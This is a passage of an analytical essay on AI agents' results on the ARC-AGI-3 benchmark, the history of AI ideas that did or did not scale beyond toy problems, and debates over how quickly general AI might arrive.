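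StochasticGoose scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, using 255,964 actions, or more than 14,000 per completed level. This is weak evidence of understanding. StochasticGoose learned which actions change the screen, but its method does not estimate the player's goal. In ls20, almost any step moves something on the screen, so this knowledge would hardly narrow the choice of actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search.

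A language-model entry called Fluxonian completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, because it used less than a twentieth as many actions as StochasticGoose. ARC Prize has since limited agents on its official leaderboard to five times the human number of actions per level. People finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions, so an agent would now have to stop after at most 25, far fewer than StochasticGoose needed to learn where to click. The preview also used preliminary human data and only three hidden games, so its 12.58% is not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

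### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading language models, with 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 replays of their games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the failures. Some agents noticed what an action did but could not fit it into a general rule. Others mistook the game for a familiar one, or got through an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

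Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and its separate analyses. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reported them in December. All scores are for hidden games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
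| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the most detailed account of how a model reached human efficiency. At its maximum reasoning setting and with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people even after it could finish the games.

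Astra used moves efficiently but was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

### What the model remembers between moves

The two harnesses differ in memory. With the standard harness, a model sees the screen, reasons, and replies with a move and any notes for later turns. On the next turn it has the notes but not the reasoning behind them. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer already sells. It keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's context window.

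Preserving reasoning affected Astra's scores more than the level of reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort levels. With the Provider Adapter, they all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. On games solved with both harnesses, the runs with preserved reasoning also used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

The standard harness thus tests both solving the game and writing notes good enough to resume from. A person who had only notes to remember earlier moves by would struggle too, and ARC Prize's human testers did not have this restriction. The Provider Adapter therefore gives the fairer comparison with people in this respect. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every model the same simple interface.

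OpenAI had run into the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model then completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses made for the benchmark are not.

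That line is sensible because a specialised harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result also rules out an inability to read the screen as an explanation for the low scores in March, since the model could evidently read it well enough to win.

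Larger gains on the public games need the same caution. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in NVIDIA's harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test on the same 25 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several harnesses at 99% or more, but the scores are self-reported and the harnesses' builders could study the games. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that completes every public game by replaying people's moves.

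### The Duck

Tufa Labs returned in 2026 with a very different agent, the Duck, which won ARC Prize's first milestone award in June. It runs Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which is small for a language model but a thousand times the size of HRM. The harness turns the game state into Python variables. The model writes a few lines of code to examine them, runs the code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It can view the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

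The team found that its hand-made tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. The team credits the gains to better base models and to letting the model see pictures. ARC Prize gives no scores for the versions with hand-made tools, so the size of the effect is unknown. However, the third-placed team had a similar experience and got its best run with all the extra components of its framework switched off.

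Tufa Labs also won the final competition in December, with 72.56% according to Faisal. Competition entries cannot use the largest commercial models, because ARC Prize allows no internet access during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It does not train on the test games or use a learned exploration policy, which was the core of StochasticGoose. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together rather than any one component.

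So a harness can matter a great deal even when game-specific tools do not help. The successful harnesses let the model keep a record of what happened, and many also let it run code.

### General training or practice on similar games?

One reading of these results is that general training overtook a purpose-built learner. StochasticGoose started each game with almost no prior knowledge and used most of its actions to discover things that a person, or a model trained on text and images, would guess immediately. The language models already had concepts such as "key", "obstacle" and "rotate", and only had to work out which ones applied. Tufa Labs itself moved from purpose-built learners to language models.

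This comparison is incomplete because the community leaderboard lists no ARC-AGI-3 agent built on Soar, ACT-R, NARS, AXIOM or Dreamer. StochasticGoose was a simple program written for a 30-day contest, so it doesn't represent the best that reinforcement learning can do. The results show that language models can do this task, but not how well the older designs would do.

It is also uncertain how general the models' training was. Companies could have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. The technical report suggests that this happened with the earlier ARC tests, by accident or by design. When Google's Gemini 3 was shown grids of plain numbers, it mentioned the colours that ARC assigns to them, although nobody had told it the colour code.

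The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3 was released. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

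Kamradt is right that a single game is weak evidence, but the difference in the size of the gains is what we would expect if practice on similar games explained part of the improvement. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because the hidden games use mostly different rules from the public ones and a model still has to discover them. Separating the effect of practice from a better ability to discover rules would require new kinds of games that no company had a reason to prepare for.

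### Symbolic models written by a neural network

The other reading is more favourable to the ideas behind the older architectures. Astra's notes described the games in a compact symbolic shorthand that it made up as it played. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

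When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. AERA learned in a similar way, by revising explicit models after failed predictions, but its designers had supplied its categories of object, whereas Astra worked out what the objects were from a grid of coloured cells.

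Rodionov tested whether an agent needs such a model in code by comparing four versions of a coding agent, all able to run Python, on the 25 public games. The first kept its theory of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a working simulator, and the third also had to simplify that simulator from time to time. The fourth added tools and instructions for checking that the simulator reproduced every screen seen so far.

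With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with checks performed best at every setting, though sometimes narrowly, and it used far more resources. The simulator alone did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the agent that used words outperformed the simulator-only version. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than switching versions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, the agent that used words completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

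Requiring a strong model to build a simulator therefore seems unnecessary on these games, at least when the model can write small programs as needed. Checking a theory against the record still helped. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game and did not use hidden games, so the small differences are weak evidence.

### Old parts in new agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, the 2023 paper that applied the older vocabulary to language models, calls its framework CoALA. It divides an agent into memories, actions and a decision cycle. Some actions affect the outside world, and others are internal, such as reasoning, looking something up or storing it. In each cycle the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. These parts match both Soar and the agents that play ARC-AGI-3:

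| Part in CoALA | In Soar | In agents playing ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current goals, perceptions and intermediate results | The text and images the model can currently read |
| Episodic memory | Recorded episodes | A log of past screens and actions |
| Semantic memory | A long-term store of facts | Files of confirmed and rejected rules |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights, the harness code and scripts the agent writes |
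| Decision cycle | Propose, compare and select operators | Propose moves, sometimes test them in a simulator, then act |

CoALA is broad enough to describe almost any agent with a memory, so OmegaClaw's fit with it is no evidence that Soar's particular mechanisms were right. Soar selects an operator by a fixed procedure that anyone can inspect, while a language model does most of its proposing and choosing inside its weights. The Provider Adapter supports the older view better, because it raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% by changing only what the agent remembers, not the model's weights.

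The largest difference is where the knowledge comes from. People wrote TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules, and Rosie needed a teacher to explain each game. A language model gets most of its knowledge from training and works out the rest during play. Its weights usually stay fixed while it plays, so it stores what it learns about a new game in its context and files. Javed doubts that such memory can replace changes to the weights. It evidently can for games that most people finish in minutes, but these games are too short to test whether it would suffice over months or years.

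### What ARC Prize does and does not infer

Astra's result is strong evidence of broad learning ability, because one model handled dozens of games that outsiders had designed and kept hidden. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it does not call Astra AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI.

Its reasons concern the games, which are small and turn-based. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. The designers also kept perception and controls simple so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning. By these standards ARC-AGI-3 is still a collection of toy problems, though a far more varied one than most of the older architectures faced. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an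 agent to develop new ideas as well as apply known ones.

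## What happened when ideas tested on small problems were scaled up

The language models that now finish ARC-AGI-3 rely on techniques that researchers first tried on problems even smaller than its games. Other ideas looked just as promising on small problems but made little progress beyond them. A useful comparison of such cases covers the small demonstration, what people added to scale it up, and what happened next.

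### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. A memorandum from RAND, where Shaw worked, describes it as a way to explore the general mechanisms of problem solving and how people solve problems. GPS compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. For example, if a sofa is in the wrong room, GPS might select "carry", find that the door is shut, and make opening the door a subgoal.

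By the end of the 1960s, GPS had worked on eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and simple integrals. People had to supply the terms for describing situations, the actions, and the table linking actions to differences for each kind. How to describe problems to GPS became a research topic, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*.

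The University of Texas at Austin course page *Problems with GPS* lists several reasons why the General Problem Solver (GPS) remained limited to small problems. Storing a complete description of the world at each step took a lot of memory, and achieving one subgoal could undo another. Reducing the difference between the current state and the goal can also be a mistake. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, two people have to come back across the river halfway through, which takes the group further from its goal.

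According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on overcoming the limits of these early programs, which led to Soar. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. However, the theory behind GPS, that people search through possible actions guided by rules of thumb, is still central to the psychology of how people solve unfamiliar problems.

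### SHRDLU and the table of blocks

Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of blocks, boxes and pyramids in typed English. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a blue pyramid that was already on a block into the box, or moving the pyramid onto a block that was in the box. SHRDLU checked the table and ruled out the first reading if no blue pyramid was on a block.

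This check worked because SHRDLU had a complete list of the objects on the table. In a real kitchen, a program that fails to find a pyramid can't conclude that there isn't one. Extending SHRDLU would also have meant adding words, objects and facts by hand, and each addition could interact with what was already there. Nobody extended it to a wide range of subjects, and Winograd later abandoned the approach.

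Robots that handled real blocks had trouble even with perception. In the early 1970s, it still took a discouraging amount of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes against a plain background.

### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers but then ran out of worthwhile ideas, and its successor had similar trouble. Lenat concluded that such programs needed common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to write it down. By 1995 Cyc had about a million statements such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

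*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found its common-sense rules. Given a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head was still wet", they asked what a reader must know to tell that the head is the horse's. They then generalised the answer, for example to "animals have heads". Generalising greatly reduced the number of rules they had to write. One rule about biological classification covers what would otherwise take around 100 million rules, each stating that two of the 10,000 most common types of living thing are distinct.

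In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. It took 2,000 person-years to reach tens of millions of statements. Hiring more people didn't help, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

Reasoning with all this knowledge also took a lot of manual work. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoning programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another program based on the answer. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. When the team switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

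Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. But Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and sees no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is more sympathetic and argues that we still have to get machines to reason about common sense.

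Lenat had expected Cyc to learn mainly by reading once it knew enough, but in 2023 people were still checking every statement by hand. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds. But Cyc has no record on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much more it could do with ten million statements than with one million.

### From a random walk to Go

Q-learning is one form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final result. In 1988 Sutton tested TD learning on a walk along five squares that starts in the middle and moves left or right at random. The task was to predict the chance of leaving at the right-hand end, which is 1/6 from the leftmost square and 5/6 from the rightmost. When both were trained on the same few walks, TD learning predicted more accurately than a standard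 method that learned only from the final results.

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM applied TD learning to backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. His program, TD-Gammon, used a small neural network instead of a table of estimates and learned by playing against itself. An early version without expert knowledge of the game was about as good as the best existing programs. Tesauro then added hand-designed features, more practice and deeper search. TD-Gammon lost to experts by about 0.25 points per game after 300,000 practice games, and a later version lost by only 0.03 after 1.5 million.

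Early attempts to repeat the backgammon result in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force players into varied positions. About 20 years later, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) combined Q-learning with a much larger neural network. Using the same settings for every game and only the screen and score as input, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games. Each game needed a new network and about 38 days' worth of play. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

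DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It learned to suggest moves from 30 million positions in human games, improved by playing against itself, and searched ahead during play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won 100–0 against the version that beat Lee. MuZero later learned without being given the rules. Like TD-Gammon, AlphaGo used self-play to train a network that evaluates positions, but it trained that network on the final results of games, so it isn't strictly a TD program.

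### Backpropagation and the transformer

Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a neural network affects the error, by passing the error backwards through the layers. Testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million runs of the network, but backpropagation gives the same information with about as much computation as a few runs.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train a network with two hidden units to recognise whether six binary digits were symmetrical. The network needed 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns. Three years later, Yann LeCun's group trained a network with about 10,000 adjustable weights to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It misread 5% of new images. In 2012 AlexNet, with 60 million weights, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. The correct label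 was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. The main additions since 1986 were more data, graphics processors, and convolutional layers, which StochasticGoose also used.

The transformer started on a harder task, translation. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. It processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next piece of text, and increased their size from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. The largest could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

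### Explosions, first steps and fruit flies

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. His survey, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), blames much of the field's disappointment on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge as more are added. For example, there are 1,140 ways to choose three facts from 20, but about 1.3 billion ways to choose three from 2,000. Lighthill thought programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the problem. He found SHRDLU remarkable but expected it to fail in a wider world because of the combinatorial explosion.

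Lighthill was right about SHRDLU and about no general system with a large knowledge base appearing in the 20th century. But he thought that recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", and LeCun's network was reading handwritten postcodes 17 years later.

John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed rules of thumb to reduce it. He defended small problems as a way to test ideas, and cited a Soviet computer scientist who called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are cheap and breed quickly, and because much of what geneticists learn from them about inheritance applies to other animals. Chess experiments, for example, tested early programmers' assumption that the main difficulty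 was evaluating positions, and showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more.

This is a good defence of small problems as experiments, provided that the mechanism also matters in larger ones. Learning from successive predictions met this condition, but SHRDLU's complete list of objects did not. McCarthy also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers report that a program has done something new without identifying what made it work. He criticised GPS's inventors for expecting too much of it, and suspected that Carnegie Mellon might be making the same mistake with production rules, from which Soar later developed.

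The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of the *first-step fallacy*, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They assumed, he argued, that an early success was the start of steady progress to the final goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by climbing further. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence. Dreyfus was less reliable about particular obstacles. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for doubting that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play table tennis. By 2024, a robot was beating amateurs at the game.

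Dreyfus's argument explains why a first step isn't enough evidence, but it applies equally to every first step. In 1988 it would have counted as much against the random walk as it had against GPS.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Lighthill's. He argues that building researchers' own knowledge into programs helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

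The two views can be reconciled. As Lighthill saw, building in knowledge is often the best way to improve a program when computing power is fixed. Sutton argues that researchers mistakenly plan as if computing power will stay fixed, when it has grown enormously.

Some later evidence supports this. According to the encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson*, a comparison of reinforcement learning methods found that general techniques for stabilising neural networks helped far more than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. But not every general method scales. The General Problem Solver used general search and stalled. The successful systems also used human knowledge. AlphaGo started from human games, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

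### What a scaling law adds

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a system's error to its size, data or computing power. The usual form is a power law:

$$L(N)=a\,N^{-b}$$

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the amount of the resource, and *a* and *b* come from the measurements. Each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the error by 10⁻ᵇ.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their error in predicting the next piece of text. The error fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076, so ten times as many parameters multiplied the error by 0.84. If data and training time are not the limit, their formula gives an error of 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for a billion. Going from 3.37 to 2.38 raises the typical probability the model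 assigns to the correct next piece from about 3% to 9%. Halving the error would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

A curve like this contains information that a single success does not. Suppose program A has an error rate of 40% after 10 training examples, 28% after 100 and 20% after 1,000, while program B has error rates of 21%, 20% and 20%. Judged only by their results at 1,000 examples, the programs would seem equally promising. But if the trends continue, A's error rate will fall to about 14% with 10,000 examples and 10% with 100,000, while B's will stay at about 20%.

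However, the trend may not continue. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for prediction error in which some error remains no matter how far models are scaled up. They also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model with 70 billion parameters and more data beat one with 280 billion parameters trained with about as much computation. Researchers also can't tell from prediction error which abilities a larger model will have.

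What researchers measure also matters. The tests of Soar's largest rule sets measured how long rule matching took, not ability. DreamerV3's curve does measure ability, but over a far narrower range of model sizes than Kaplan's, where the largest model was about two million times the size of the smallest.

### What separated the two groups

| Case | Source of task knowledge | How the cost grew | Ability measured over a range? |
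|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Programmers, for each problem | Search multiplied with every extra step | No |
| SHRDLU | Its programmer, for one table | More code and more combinations for each new subject | No |
| Cyc | Staff, one statement at a time | Thousands of years of staff time, plus new reasoning programs | No |
| TD learning and its relatives | Mostly practice, with some human games and features | A limited amount of computation per move | Partly, from TD-Gammon onwards |
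| Backpropagation | Labelled examples | Roughly in proportion to weights × examples | Yes, though mostly after its first successes |
| Transformer | Text written for other purposes | Roughly in proportion to parameters × text | Yes, over a very wide range |

People supplied knowledge in both groups, but nobody had to translate the photographs or text into rules, so adding more cost little. Costs still rose steeply in the cases that grew, because each further improvement took many times more computation. But computation was quickly getting cheaper, unlike experts' time.

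Measurement is less useful for telling the groups apart in advance, because most of the curves came after the first large successes. In 1988 nobody had a curve running from the random walk towards Go. But an observer could have seen that TD learning needed no expert to label each position, and that GPS needed a new table for every problem. Some architecture builders had little interest in such measurements. Rosenbloom writes that feasible experiments usually test parts of an architecture and miss the questions he cares about.

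The kind of representation may also matter as much as the source of knowledge. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one based on symbols and logic and the other on statistics and idealised neuroscience. The three cases that stalled all come from the first school, and the three that grew all come from the second. Chess is a partial exception, since the program that beat Kasparov combined massive search with a hand-built evaluation of positions.

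### What six famous cases leave out

These cases overrepresent successes, because historians don't describe most of the ideas that worked in a gridworld and went no further. Suppose 200 ideas work on toy problems and ten of them later scale up. If historians describe all ten successes and ten of the failures, half the ideas in their books will have scaled up, although the true share is 5%.

Whether an idea has stalled also depends on when you judge it. Twenty-six years passed between backpropagation's test on the symmetry problem and AlexNet, and in 2000 many researchers thought that neural networks had reached their limit. Better computers could in principle make an older design succeed too. This argument is weaker for Cyc than for most, because Cyc had four decades of improving hardware and its main bottleneck was human labor.

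A system scaled up on one task can also remain narrow. AlphaGo could not play chess, and its successor AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each of chess, shogi and Go. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, had weaknesses even at Go. Researchers later trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by provoking blunders that a competent amateur would avoid.

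## Whether success on small problems is evidence of general AI

Few builders of cognitive architectures care about Pong or gridworlds for their own sake. They treat a small success as a sign of what the design could do with more resources. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. The design contains nothing specific to one task.
2. It works on several different small problems.
3. Only a shortage of experience, knowledge or computation keeps it from larger problems.
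4. With enough of these, it would therefore work on large problems too.

The third step does not follow from the first two, so it needs its own evidence. The first two steps hold for the simple search program for the Eight Puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, but a computer a thousand times faster would let it solve only slightly larger problems. The third step can also fail because people made the small problem easy, as Winograd did by giving SHRDLU a complete list of the objects on its table. To support the third step, builders have to measure how performance changes as resources grow.

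### How far a passed test should move the odds

Bayes' rule applies to passes as well as to the low scores that Goertzel and Wigmore tried to explain. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result is for a design that would scale than for one that would not.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of the designs that would scale can pass a certain toy test, and so can 50% of those that would not. Passing multiplies the odds that a design would scale by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.8%. Failing multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cuts a 1% chance to about 0.2%. With these numbers, failing the test is stronger evidence against a design than passing is evidence for it.

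Five independent passes would multiply the odds that a design would scale by about 19, raising the chance from 1% to 16%. But the passes are rarely independent. The same team usually picks all five problems and describes them to the program in similar symbols, so a design that passes one will probably pass the others whether or not it would scale, and at worst five passes are no more evidence than one.

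Unreported failures weaken the evidence further. Suppose a team tries five independent problems and publishes only its successes. A design that would not scale has a 97% chance of solving at least one, compared with almost 100% for a design that would. A published success therefore raises the odds that the design would scale by only 3%.

Steady improvement over a wide range of experience is much stronger evidence. Suppose a design keeps improving on held-out tasks as its experience grows 10,000-fold, while people add no further knowledge. If 60% of the designs that would scale show this pattern and only 3% of the others do, seeing it multiplies by 20 the odds that the design would scale, which raises a 1% chance to 17%. The 3% is low because a design that depends on hand-written rules, or whose search space multiplies with every step, would probably level off within that range. It is not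 zero because the trend could end later, or the tasks could all come from one narrow family.

People can reasonably disagree about all these figures. The most important is how often a design that can't lead to general AI would have produced the same result.

### Why poor results may not be reassuring

The calculation so far has assumed that a design that could lead to general AI usually does well on small tests. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AGI to come from brain-like algorithms, warns in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a design could look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people. He hopes researchers don't find the algorithm before they know how to make it safe.

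Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with similar layers. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Even if that description is wrong, the design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to the tasks their ancestors faced on the savannah. So an algorithm that can learn all this exists, although nobody yet knows how it works.

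Byrnes expects success to come late because a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go, whereas language models became useful quickly by imitating human text. Until the brain-like system could do things that language models can't, it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming today, which outperforms other methods on a few benchmarks and has a few niche uses.

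Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to *superintelligence* would take 0 to 30 person-years of research over at most about two years. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes argues that anything that could block superintelligence would already have blocked the system from using language or doing original intellectual work. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AGI.

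Others also expect success to come late. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests a way to train very large networks that would perform "poorly up until the end".

If Byrnes is right, designs that would scale and designs that would not both look unimpressive today. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then close to 1, so poor results on toy problems are no reason to be less concerned about a design.

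### Some design, but not a named one

Poor results are not evidence for a design. The cortex proves that at least one suitable algorithm exists, but this supports a particular design, such as Monty, only if the design copies whatever makes the cortex work, and nobody knows what that is. Byrnes himself points out that there are dozens of conflicting theories of the cortical layers, and that the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use.

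Suppose there were 50 incompatible theories, one of which had to be right, and no evidence to choose between them. Each would have a 2% chance of being right. The real figure is lower, because the right theory may not be among them.

The cortex is also better evidence that the algorithm exists than that engineers could improve a mediocre copy in 0 to 30 person-years. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the cortex, but that does not directly show how long engineers would need.

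### Would there be warning signs?

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that progress towards AGI should be visible, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. On this argument, somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano makes the testable forecast that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

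Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that progress will be sudden. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he objects that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to put on the graph, without looking smooth at the time. Byrnes adds that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

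A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that an early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. Companies with large data centres would run it anyway, the commenter argues, and it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also disputes the comparison with Go, estimating that a program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player. The commenter adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took years of research to reach their present level.

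The history of learning algorithms supports Christiano's view. TD-Gammon played backgammon well 24 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and neural networks read postcodes 23 years before AlexNet. Two cases can't rule out an exception, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. But the bottleneck the commenter describes is plausible, so Byrnes needs a stronger argument than that he can't think of one.

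Decades without useful intermediate results count heavily against a design if Christiano is right, but hardly at all if Byrnes is right.

### How soon a new approach might arrive

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think AGI must be far away because language models can't get there. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In a common form, if an approach has led the field for *t* years, the chance that another arrives within the next *s* years is

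$$P=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. By the same formula, an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years.

The formula is crude, and its answer depends on which milestone one counts. For example, Alexander also lists models that reason before answering, which he dates to 2024, and by the formula an advance of that size would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. Still, he is right that needing a new idea doesn't by itself put AGI decades away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer.

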